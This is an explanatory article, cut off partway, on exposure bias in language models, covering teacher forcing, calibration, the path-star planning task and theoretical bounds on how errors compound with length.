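# Exposure Bias in Language Models: Teacher Forcing, Accumulating Errors and Overconfident Generation

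## Teacher forcing and generation

Exposure bias is a mismatch between how a language model is trained and how it generates text. During training, the model predicts each word of a human-written text from the words before it. During generation, it has to continue its own earlier output, including any mistakes. The term also covers the harms that researchers attribute to this mismatch, including errors that accumulate as a text gets longer, repetition, invented facts, and high confidence in wrong output. Researchers disagree about how much of this the mismatch explains.

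### Predicting the next token

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prefix, the tokens already present, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

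A model that builds a text this way, token by token, with each prediction depending on all the tokens before it, is autoregressive. The probability of a whole sequence $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is then a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p_\theta(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The equation is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. Training looks for parameters that make human-written text probable, which amounts to minimising the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the tokens:

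$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The loss for each token depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.44 gives 0.82, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

### One sentence, twice

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model trains on the sentence "So long and thanks for all the fish". Given the prefix "So long and thanks for", it assigns the correct sixth word, "all", a probability of 0.44, for a loss of 0.82. The prefix for the seventh word is "So long and thanks for all", and it would be the same even if the model had put nearly all its probability on "your". The model then assigns "the" a probability of 0.77, for a loss of 0.26, and goes on to predict "fish" from the correct seven words.

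During generation, the model has no correct sentence to rely on. Suppose it samples each word according to its probability and draws "your", which has a 15% probability, as the sixth word. Suppose it then draws a second "the" by mistake.

| Word to predict | Prefix in training | Prefix in generation |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | So long and thanks for | So long and thanks for |
| 7th | So long and thanks for all | So long and thanks for your |
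| 8th | So long and thanks for all the | So long and thanks for your the |

The seventh-word prefix in the right-hand column, "So long and thanks for your help", differs from the training sentence but contains no mistake. Experiments on exposure bias have to distinguish between departing from a reference text and making a mistake. The eighth-word prefix includes "thanks for your the", which hardly anyone has ever written, so the model has to predict the next word by generalising from other prefixes.

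The same model can also produce quite different prefixes depending on the decoding method, the rule for choosing tokens from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each, and retains the few with the highest total probability. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability, often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened the distribution. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, which is why sampling is the usual choice for large language models, while beam search works well for constrained tasks such as translation.

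### Why models train on correct prefixes

Teacher forcing trains a model to predict each token from the correct preceding tokens, even where the model would have produced different ones. It is like an exam in several parts where the teacher marks each part and gives the student the right answer before the next one begins, so that a mistake in part one does not ruin the rest. Later papers usually cite *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989) for the method. That paper is about recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. The term is slightly older. *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pearlmutter, 1988), a report dated December 31 of that year, already lists teacher forcing among the elaborations of a training procedure.

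Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that teacher forcing follows from the maximum likelihood objective and is not a shortcut added to it. When the chain rule is used to write the log-likelihood of a human text, every term in the sum is conditioned on the human prefix. There is therefore no reason to train on generated prefixes instead if likelihood is the only objective.

Teacher forcing also has practical advantages, including stability. Early in training, a model's own tokens are close to random, and it learns poorly from random prefixes. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of prefix in a network that writes image captions. With teacher forcing, the network scored 28.8 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions. When every training prefix came from the network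 itself, it scored 11.2. On a second task, producing the grammatical structure of a sentence, training on the network's own prefixes often led to invalid structures. The caption scores probably overstate the case against training on a model's own text, because the target at each step was still the next word of the human caption, even when the network's words had diverged from it. The results do show that replacing the prefixes without changing the targets works badly.

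The other reason is speed, which is the more important one for today's models. A recurrent network must compute its state at one position before it can compute the next, so a training text of a thousand tokens takes a thousand sequential steps. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, which has no such running state. Each position draws on other positions directly, and a mask hides the later ones so that a prediction depends only on earlier tokens. A transformer can make all thousand predictions at once because the number of sequential operations in a layer stays constant as the text gets longer, whereas in a recurrent layer it grows in proportion to the length.

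But it can do this only because the human text supplies all thousand prefixes in advance. If the prefixes are to contain the model's own tokens, the model has to generate them first, and *Parallel Scheduled Sampling (2019)* describes the original procedure for mixing them in as inherently sequential. Bengio and colleagues had found that procedure not meaningfully slower than ordinary training. Their recurrent networks already ran step by step, so there was presumably little parallelism to lose.

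### How the mismatch got its name

The experiment with self-generated captions was a side result. Bengio and colleagues worried mainly about the opposite danger, that a network trained only on correct prefixes would be fragile when it generated text. They argued that an early mistake becomes part of the input and can take the network into internal states it never reached in training, where it makes more mistakes. They credited earlier work on control and reinforcement learning, which had dealt with the same problem in systems that make a series of decisions. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, gradually mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefixes.

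A few months later, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. It referred to the discrepancy between training and generation that arises because a model is trained only on words from the data, never on its own predictions. They expected this to make errors accumulate quickly, and proposed training on a score for the whole generated sequence.

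There is little doubt that the mismatch exists. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated it in a recurrent network that synthesises speech, by plotting the network's internal states in two dimensions while it followed real recordings and while it ran on its own output. By step 500 the two sets of states occupied clearly distinct regions. The paper's training method, which pushes the two sets together, made them largely overlap. Yet when the researchers applied the method to word-level language modelling, they observed no difference from teacher forcing. A measurable gap between training and generation need not do much damage, or at least not damage that a given test will detect.

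### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of exposure bias often conflate three claims: that the mismatch between training and generation lowers the quality of the text, that this drop in quality grows with the text's length, and that the model becomes overconfident in its errors. Any of them could be true without the others. Schmidt also objects that authors use "teacher forcing" and "exposure bias" interchangeably, when teacher forcing is at most a cause and exposure bias is a symptom.

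The claim about quality is causal, so testing it calls for an experiment that changes only the prefix. For instance, the same model can continue human text and its own text, and both continuations can be judged by the same standard. A higher benchmark score from a new training method is not enough, since the method may simply have produced a better model. According to Schmidt, as of 2019 nobody had managed to separate exposure bias from how well a model fits held-out text in general, and the only evidence that the bias had shrunk was small improvements in fit.

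The claim about length concerns the error at each position, because error accumulation means that the error per token rises as generation goes on. A model that gets one token in a hundred wrong will make about ten errors in a thousand tokens and twenty in two thousand. The total doubles, but errors have not accumulated, because the rate is the same. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) first measure how far a model's errors exceed what a constant rate would give. They then check separately whether a larger excess goes with lower-quality text, meaning more repetition and a narrower vocabulary.

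Testing for overconfidence also requires measuring confidence and accuracy at the same positions, after both human-written and model-written prefixes. After its first mistake, a model might go badly wrong while spreading its probability thinly over many tokens, which would make it inaccurate but not overconfident. A model can also be overconfident without exposure bias. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that a 110-layer image classifier had an average confidence substantially above its accuracy. Exposure bias cannot be the reason, because such a classifier outputs one label per image and never receives its own output as input. Overconfidence in a language model is therefore weak evidence of exposure bias unless it is shown to be worse on the model's own text than on human-written text.

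### Measuring confidence

Calibration is agreement between confidence and actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 of them should be right. Guo and colleagues state the perfect case as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of predictions, so the usual practice is to sort them into bins by confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions:

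$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

There are $M$ bins and $n$ predictions, and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Other measures exist, but scientific publications usually report this one, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning (2026)*.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. Sixty fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.75. The other forty have an average confidence of 0.55, and 24 are right, an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model was overconfident in the large bin and slightly underconfident in the small one, but the formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so a high ECE alone does not establish overconfidence. Overconfidence is the signed difference between average confidence and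 accuracy, which here is 0.76 − 0.69 = 0.07 over all the predictions.

Applying these definitions to language models takes some care. An image has a label, and a human-written prefix has the next token the human wrote, although other tokens might have fit as well. A model-written prefix has no such token, so measuring calibration during generation requires another standard of correctness, and the result depends partly on which standard is used.

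"Confidence" can also refer to two quantities. Token probability is the probability a model assigns to a token before choosing it. Stated confidence is text the model generates, such as "I am 95% sure". When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model may give the token "Charles" a probability of only 0.6 because "Darwin" would be an equally good way to begin. The 0.6 then reflects uncertainty about wording, and the answer may be right every time. A model can also generate "I am 95% sure", with a high probability for each token, directly after an answer whose tokens were improbable.

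## What training on correct text leaves undetermined

Teacher forcing trains a model toward the right target, although the name "exposure bias" suggests otherwise. The training loss uses only human-written prefixes, but it still measures how far the model's own output is from human text. The trouble is that a model that misses the target even slightly will sometimes generate prefixes for which the loss doesn't measure its predictions.

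### The loss already concerns generated text

The usual measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over texts $w$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{w} p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The KL divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) states the convention that a text with $p(w) = 0$ adds nothing to the sum, however probable it is under $q$.

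Let $p$ be the distribution of human-written text and $p_\theta$ the model's. Averaged over human texts, the loss for a whole text splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(w)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\bigl[-\log p(w)\bigr] + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The expected loss is the entropy of human text plus the KL divergence. The divergence is the average of $\log p(w) - \log p_\theta(w)$ over human text, so adding the entropy cancels the $\log p(w)$ term and leaves the loss. The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so minimising the loss means minimising the KL divergence.

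The $p_\theta(w)$ in this loss is the chain-rule product of next-token probabilities. A model that samples freely draws each token from those same probabilities, so it generates the text $w$ with probability $p_\theta(w)$. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) derive the identity in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* and warn against calling the objective biased just because training uses human prefixes.

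If training brought the divergence to zero, generated prefixes would have the same distribution as human-written ones. Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024) note in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* that, with unlimited data, maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters if regularity conditions hold and the model family contains the true distribution. The word "bias" is misleading here because a better fit would shrink the mismatch between generated and human-written prefixes.

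The identity applies only to plain sampling. Greedy decoding, beam search and a lowered temperature generate from a different distribution, so with them even a perfectly fitted model's output would differ from human text.

### Schmidt's argument

Schmidt regards what people call exposure bias as a lack of generalisation, judged by a standard other than likelihood that usually nobody has written down. Ordinary teacher forcing does not prevent a large enough model from matching its training distribution, but people want the model to behave sensibly on sequences outside the data.

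Held-out likelihood is a poor measure of the quality of the text a model generates. Suppose a model generates three sentences with equal probability, none of them in the test set. Two are good and one is malformed. Probability assigned to any of the three is unavailable for the test sentences, so all three lower the score by the same amount.

If Schmidt is right, mixing a model's own tokens into its training prefixes works as a regulariser, a technique that gives up some fit to the training data for a better fit to new data. Schmidt's experiment on a million sentences from books shows this pattern. An ordinary recurrent language model had a loss of 47.65 per sentence on its training text and 53.01 on held-out text. With scheduled sampling set to use the correct token 99% of the time, the training loss rose to 48.08 and the held-out loss fell to 52.90. The held-out loss fell by only about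 0.2%, so the result is weak support for Schmidt's argument.

Describing exposure bias as a generalisation problem widens the choice of remedies, though any harm from the problem remains. Any method that improves the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prefixes would work, whether or not it trains the model on its own text.

### A corpus of two strings

Malagutti and colleagues prove a version of the KL divergence that shows where the loss applies. It breaks the divergence between whole texts into divergences between next-token predictions, one for each prefix $x$:

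$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{x} \pi(x) \, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

The weight $\pi(x)$ is the probability that a human text begins with $x$. If no human text begins that way, the weight is zero.

In an example corpus, half the strings are "AAA" and half are "BBB". A model trained on it starts with each letter half the time, as it should, but switches letters at the second position 2% of the time. After "AA" or "BB", it always repeats the letter.

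| Prefix | Weight | Next letter in the corpus | Probability the model gives it | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | A or B, equally often | 0.5 each | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | A | 0.98 | 0.0101 |
| B | 0.5 | B | 0.98 | 0.0101 |
| AA | 0.5 | A | 1 | 0 |
| BB | 0.5 | B | 1 | 0 |
| AB or BA | 0 | none | anything | 0 |

The divergence is 0.0202, and the total loss per string is 0.6931 + 0.0202 = 0.7133. The last row adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model predicts there. Two models could have exactly the same loss even if one puts 0.99 on a single letter after "AB" and the other puts 0.5 on each. Yet 2% of generated strings reach "AB" or "BA", and from then on the model's predictions depend entirely on how it generalises.

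Real models do make switches of this kind. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the actual next token approaches zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) argues that models therefore place a little probability on many tokens, including some that would never follow. The loss limits how often a model departs from the corpus in this way, since a 2% switching rate adds 0.02 to the loss per string and a 20% rate would add 0.22. It does not limit what happens afterwards. *Stability as a Liability* (2026) states more generally that maximum likelihood places no direct constraint on behaviour outside the training examples.

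A small experiment shows the same freedom in a trained network. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Given prompts in which an a came after a b, which no training string contains, the model still completed 43.7% of the strings with equal numbers of each letter. Two further models had an extra training term, one with helpful examples and one with poisoned ones. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their success rates on these prompts differed widely. The extra terms were needed to make the models differ, so the experiment is evidence that the loss permits such differences, but not that ordinary training tends to produce them.

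### From undetermined to overconfident

The overconfidence account of exposure bias starts from this gap. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, for example, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) call teacher forcing a "comfort zone" and argue that it leaves the model overconfident and unable to recover when it drifts.

The algebra shows only that training leaves the model's confidence after "AB" undetermined, not that it is too high. A model that splits its probability evenly after "AB" fits the corpus as well as one that is nearly certain. The corpus has no right answer after "AB", so it is unclear what "too high" would mean.

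There is still a reason to expect high confidence. Two simple rules fit the corpus perfectly after the first letter: copy the previous letter, or copy the first letter. After "AB", the first rule gives B and the second gives A. Because both rules always worked in the corpus, a network that has learned only one will probably apply it with near certainty, while a network that has learned something of both may give each letter a probability close to 0.5. If models mostly learn one sharp rule and apply it to generated prefixes, the overconfidence account is right. Whether they do depends on how networks generalise, and only measurements of confidence on generated prefixes can establish it.

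### Real text is less clear-cut

The two-string corpus exaggerates the problem. A lookup table could store any number for "AB", but a neural network computes every prediction with the same parameters, so training on "AA" and "BB" also changes the prediction after "AB". *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* gives the example of a network that is trained on "house" in some context and learns that "home" could appear there too. Training on correct strings alone raised the success rate of Reizinger and colleagues' transformer on the impossible prompts from zero to 43.7%.

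A prefix that is merely new also does little harm to a model's predictions. Almost any fifty-word passage is one that nobody has written before, including those in a held-out test set, and language models predict those reasonably well. A generated prefix is a problem only if it is unfamiliar in some way that human-written prefixes are not.

Web text also contains plenty of mistakes, some followed by corrections. If one string in every hundred in the corpus were "ABB", the prefix "AB" would have a weight of 0.01, and a model that gave B a probability of 0.5 there would add about 0.007 to its average loss per string. That small penalty would still push the model towards a definite answer. Shen and colleagues themselves complain that raw training data is noisy, which is in tension with the idea that models see only correct text. Their argument is stronger for the stage they mainly discuss, supervised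 fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns from example answers that are treated as expert work. Still, the mistakes in web text are human ones, and a model's own may be different.

Training also constrains a model only weakly on rare prefixes. Reizinger and colleagues consider an idealised data source that infers a task from examples in its prompt. They prove that another model can be arbitrarily close to this source in KL divergence and still give a different answer once the prompt is long enough. Long, odd prompts are so improbable that errors on them add almost nothing to the divergence.

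He and colleagues construct a toy model that predicts badly after the letter it generates most often, but they argue that training would hardly ever produce such a model. Maximum likelihood makes a model often generate the prefixes that are common in the data, and these are also the prefixes it has been trained on most. This is a good argument against widespread damage, but it does not rule out problems in the minority of generations that go wrong, like the 2% in the example.

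### When correct prefixes teach a shortcut

Teacher forcing can also fail on prefixes that training covers fully. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a path-finding problem now known as the path-star task. The graph is a star, with several arms of equal length running outwards from a central start node. The model receives a shuffled list of the edges, the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to output the path from start to goal.

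Suppose the arms are 7→3→9→1 and 7→4→6→2, and the goal is 2. The answer is 7, 4, 6, 2. Only the choice between 3 and 4 is difficult, because both are neighbours of 7. According to *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026), an autoregressive model must find the goal in the graph, identify its arm and trace the edges back to the centre before it can generate the 4. This is trivial for a program, because every node except the centre has exactly one edge leading into it.

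With teacher forcing, the model predicts each node from the correct nodes before it:

| Node to predict | Correct path so far | Enough to get it right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | Trace back from 2 through 6 to 4 |
| 6 | 7, 4 | Copy the node that 4 points to |
| 2 | 7, 4, 6 | Copy the node that 6 points to |

The model can predict every node after 4 by copying. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned to copy, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn to trace the path backwards. The only remaining training signal for that comes from the node after the start. A model that gets even one backward step wrong will usually arrive at the wrong node and get no credit for the steps it got right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, under certain assumptions,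 finding the right combination of steps takes time exponential in the length of the path.

The experiments used 200,000 training graphs with randomly numbered nodes, and test graphs of the same shape. The results below are the percentage of test graphs on which GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer, produced the entire path correctly. The node counts include the start node.

| Arms | Nodes per path | Guessing an arm | Standard training | Dummy prefixes | Reversed path |
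|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Models given standard training did no better than guessing, including a small transformer trained from scratch and a model with the recurrent Mamba architecture. To confirm the cause, Bachmann and Nagarajan placed a random neighbour of the start node in the answer and let the models continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed whichever arm they were on at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the small transformer was given the correct neighbour instead, it completed the path almost perfectly, even on paths of length 40.

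This failure differs from exposure bias, which requires a flawed prefix. Here the model goes wrong at the first node it has to choose, after a correct prefix of a kind it saw throughout training. A model that guesses between two arms incurs a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, at that node on every new graph. The objective therefore does determine the better solution, but training does not find it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective.

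### What makes the first choice learnable

The shortcut is only part of the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the difficult node, with no later node to copy, it still only guessed. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) calls the shortcut a red herring for this reason. The shortcut leaves the model with the goal as its only clue to the correct arm, but does not explain why that clue is so hard to use.

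The difficulty of the task depends on the length of the arms. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) considered it an open question whether teacher forcing could teach the task to an ordinary autoregressive transformer at all. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, found that it can when the arms are short. They asked only for the difficult node and trained each model on arms of a single length. A small transformer trained from scratch succeeded when the arms had three nodes after the start and failed abruptly at four. Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest arms had four, so the two results agree. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five nodes. GPT-5.4, given examples in its prompt and with its reasoning turned off, reached seven.

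Xu and colleagues also found that models trained on five-node arms could solve arms of up to eight nodes, although models trained directly on arms of six to eight nodes never did better than guessing. So the models can carry out the longer search but cannot discover it from the final answer alone. When the training examples wrote out the backward search step by step, the models solved arms of twenty nodes after only 20 training updates.

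Other remedies also supply the missing intermediate steps in some form:

- Reversing the answer, so that the path starts at the goal, turns every prediction into a simple lookup. It works almost everywhere, but somebody has to know in advance that backwards is the easy direction.
- Replacing the correct prefix with dummy tokens takes away the nodes that the model would copy from. The results above show that this works on some graphs and fails completely on others, where the model cannot even fit its training data.
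- Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, insert a piece of the later path, between special markers, just before the difficult node. Accuracy on five-node paths rose from guessing to 100% with two, five and twenty arms. On ten-node paths with two arms, ordinary generation stayed near 50%, but one version of the method reached 91% when the model first generated a subgoal for itself.
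- Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, train a model to predict several coming tokens at once, though it still generates one at a time. With two arms and five-node paths, predicting just two tokens ahead gave 100% accuracy after half a million examples. Next-token training stayed at 50% however much data it had.
- Masked diffusion models fill in blanked-out tokens without having to go from left to right. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), several of them came close to perfect accuracy with five arms, while the autoregressive baseline stayed at one in five.

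None of these remedies trains a model on its own mistakes. Thankaraj et al. and Huang et al. even keep teacher forcing and change only what the model has to predict from the correct prefix. This is good evidence that the path-star failure and exposure bias need different remedies.

Huang and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit of predicting several tokens comes from blocking the shortcut. They used a binary tree, in which the path branches at every intermediate node and copying doesn't help. On this task, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, which supports the shortcut explanation. Predicting several tokens was still better in most settings, so it must also help in some other way. For a simplified two-layer transformer, they prove that the extra prediction gives the first layer its own training signal. That layer learns to attend to the goal, and the next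 layer finds the node that leads to the goal.

Success rates also depend on how many different graphs a model trains on. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that some earlier work generated new graphs for every training batch. Some of the same methods did worse with the original fixed set of 200,000 graphs.

Large pretrained models can fail the task in a way that looks like overconfidence. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) uses graphs with 25 arms for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 50 problems in 16 attempts each. Choosing an arm at random and following it to the end would solve about half of them in that many attempts. According to the paper, the model concentrated its probability on a wrong arm at the first choice, before it had generated any mistake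 to build on.

It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary writing. Huang and colleagues found that predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle. The gain on Countdown, an arithmetic game, was much smaller, from 60% to 65%. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories with planned plot twists would suffer, because the author must decide the resolution before writing the set-up. They have not tested this, and say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text at all.

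## Do errors grow with length? The theoretical bounds

A longer text gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so the number of mistakes usually rises with length. It is less obvious whether the rate rises too. Theorists have proved bounds that range from no growth to growth in proportion to length. The bounds differ mainly in what they assume about recovery after a mistake and about how closely the best available model can match human text.

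### The constant-error argument

Yann LeCun, a neural-network researcher at New York University and Meta, made the best-known argument at a public debate in March 2023, New York University's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). As LeCun restated it in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), each new token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If $p = 1 - e$ is the chance that a token is fine, the chance that all $n$ tokens are fine is

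$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n = p^n$$

The probability $p^n$ that all $n$ tokens are correct falls to one half at $n = \ln 2 / (-\ln p)$, which is 69 tokens for $p = 0.99$ and 693 for $p = 0.999$. To have an even chance of making no errors over 10,000 tokens, a model could make only about one error per 14,000 tokens. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed" without a major redesign.

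LeCun's formula gives the chance that a text contains no errors, which is a strict standard. A model that gets one token in a thousand wrong has only a 37% chance of writing a thousand tokens without an error. This is not error accumulation, because the model's error rate stays constant as the text gets longer. The formula would apply even to a model that continued its own text exactly as well as human text.

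The argument depends on the assumptions that errors are independent, meaning the chance of an error is the same at every token whatever came before, and that no later token can make up for an error. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports another version of the slide in which the independence assumption is explicit.

If errors aren't independent, the same average error rate can give a very different result. Suppose a model answers half of all questions without errors and gets 2% of tokens wrong in the other half. The average error rate is 1%, so the formula gives a 0.004% chance of a flawless 1,000-token answer, but the real chance is 50%. Dependence can also increase the number of errors, if one error makes others more likely. This doesn't change the chance of a flawless text, because the first error has already ruled that out. People attribute this increase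 to exposure bias, and LeCun's formula doesn't account for it.

If a model can recover from errors, its chance of being on track need not fall toward zero as the text gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests treating generation as moving between two states, on track and off track. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the track and $r$ of returning to it, the chance of being on track settles at $r/(r+e)$ as the text grows. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, that is about 91%. Miranda has in mind systems with a verifier, such as a proof checker that rejects an invalid step so that the model can try again. Recovery is possible in a worked solution, where the model can redo a wrong step, but not in a password, where every character has to be right.

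What should count as an error is also debatable. A participant in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* objects that text can drift away from the training data without becoming incoherent or false.

### Text generation as imitation

A more careful theory comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recorded demonstrations, such as a person steering a car in a racing game. Arora and colleagues translate text generation into its terms:

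| Imitation learning | Text generation |
|---|---|
| State, the situation the learner faces | Prefix |
| Action | Next token |
| Policy, the rule for choosing actions | The model's next-token probabilities |
| Expert | The source of the human-written text |
| Moving to the next state | Adding the token to the prefix |
| Behavior cloning | Teacher forcing |

Behavior cloning trains the learner to predict the expert's actions in the situations the expert encountered. If the loss is the negative log probability of the expert's action, this is the same as teacher forcing.

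A car that has drifted can return to exactly the line it left, with no trace of the mistake. A language model's mistake, however, stays in the prefix, so the model has to recover in later tokens while still conditioning on it.

### How one slip can spoil the rest

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total error of behavior cloning can grow with the square of the number of steps. The derivation is short if the expert always makes the same choice in the same state.

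Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner chooses wrongly at step $t$ in the states the expert visits there, and let $\epsilon$ be the average over $T$ steps. Each wrong step costs one point. Until its first mistake, the learner has made the same choices as the expert, so it is still in a state the expert would visit. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case, every step from there on is wrong, which costs $T - t + 1$ points. Adding up the possibilities gives

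$$\text{total error} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

If the learner instead does as well in its own states as in the expert's, the total is $T\epsilon$. It can never exceed $T$, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound, up to a constant, as the smaller of $T$ and $T^2\epsilon$. For an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of wrong steps is:

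| Steps | Constant error rate | First slip spoils every later step | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The gap between the second and third columns is the extra error that accumulation could add. A test on human-written prefixes would give the same score in both cases.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen from 2006 that is closer to text. A model predicts each symbol in a sequence from the one before, with error rate $\epsilon$ when the previous symbol is correct. When it runs on its own output, the expected number of mistakes is

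$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

A model that copies the previous letter, one of the possible rules for the "AAA" and "BBB" corpus, behaves in this way. One slip makes every later letter wrong until a second slip reverses it. If the model slips 1% of the time, about 29 of 100 letters will be wrong on average, compared with one if every letter had a 1% chance of being wrong. The model copies just as reliably after a slip as before it, so its errors accumulate when measured against the reference string but not against the copying rule. Some quadratic growth can therefore come from the choice of what to measure errors against, without any loss of skill on unfamiliar prefixes.

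Arora and colleagues apply the range from $T\epsilon$ to $T^2\epsilon$ to language models and measure where GPT-2 falls within it. Neither end is a guaranteed bound for their measure of error. The lower end assumes that errors do not accumulate, but a model could in principle do better if its own text were easier to continue than human text. The upper end requires the loss at each step to be at least as large as the probability of a mistake, but Arora and colleagues use a KL divergence, which can be smaller. For example, if two tokens are equally likely in human text and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is only about 0.02, although the model shifts a tenth of the probability from one token to the other.

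The bound also takes $\epsilon$ as given. In the example that Ross and Bagnell used to show that quadratic growth is possible, a learner can learn the task perfectly from one demonstration, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). The example proves that a small $\epsilon$ can lead to a large total error, but not that training would produce such an $\epsilon$.

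### Recoverability

The worst case occurs when one mistake ruins every later step. Ross and colleagues measure how much harm a mistake can do with a number, $u$, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a car drifts towards the edge of the road, an expert can steer back within a few steps, so $u$ is small. If the car goes over a cliff, $u$ is as large as the number of steps left.

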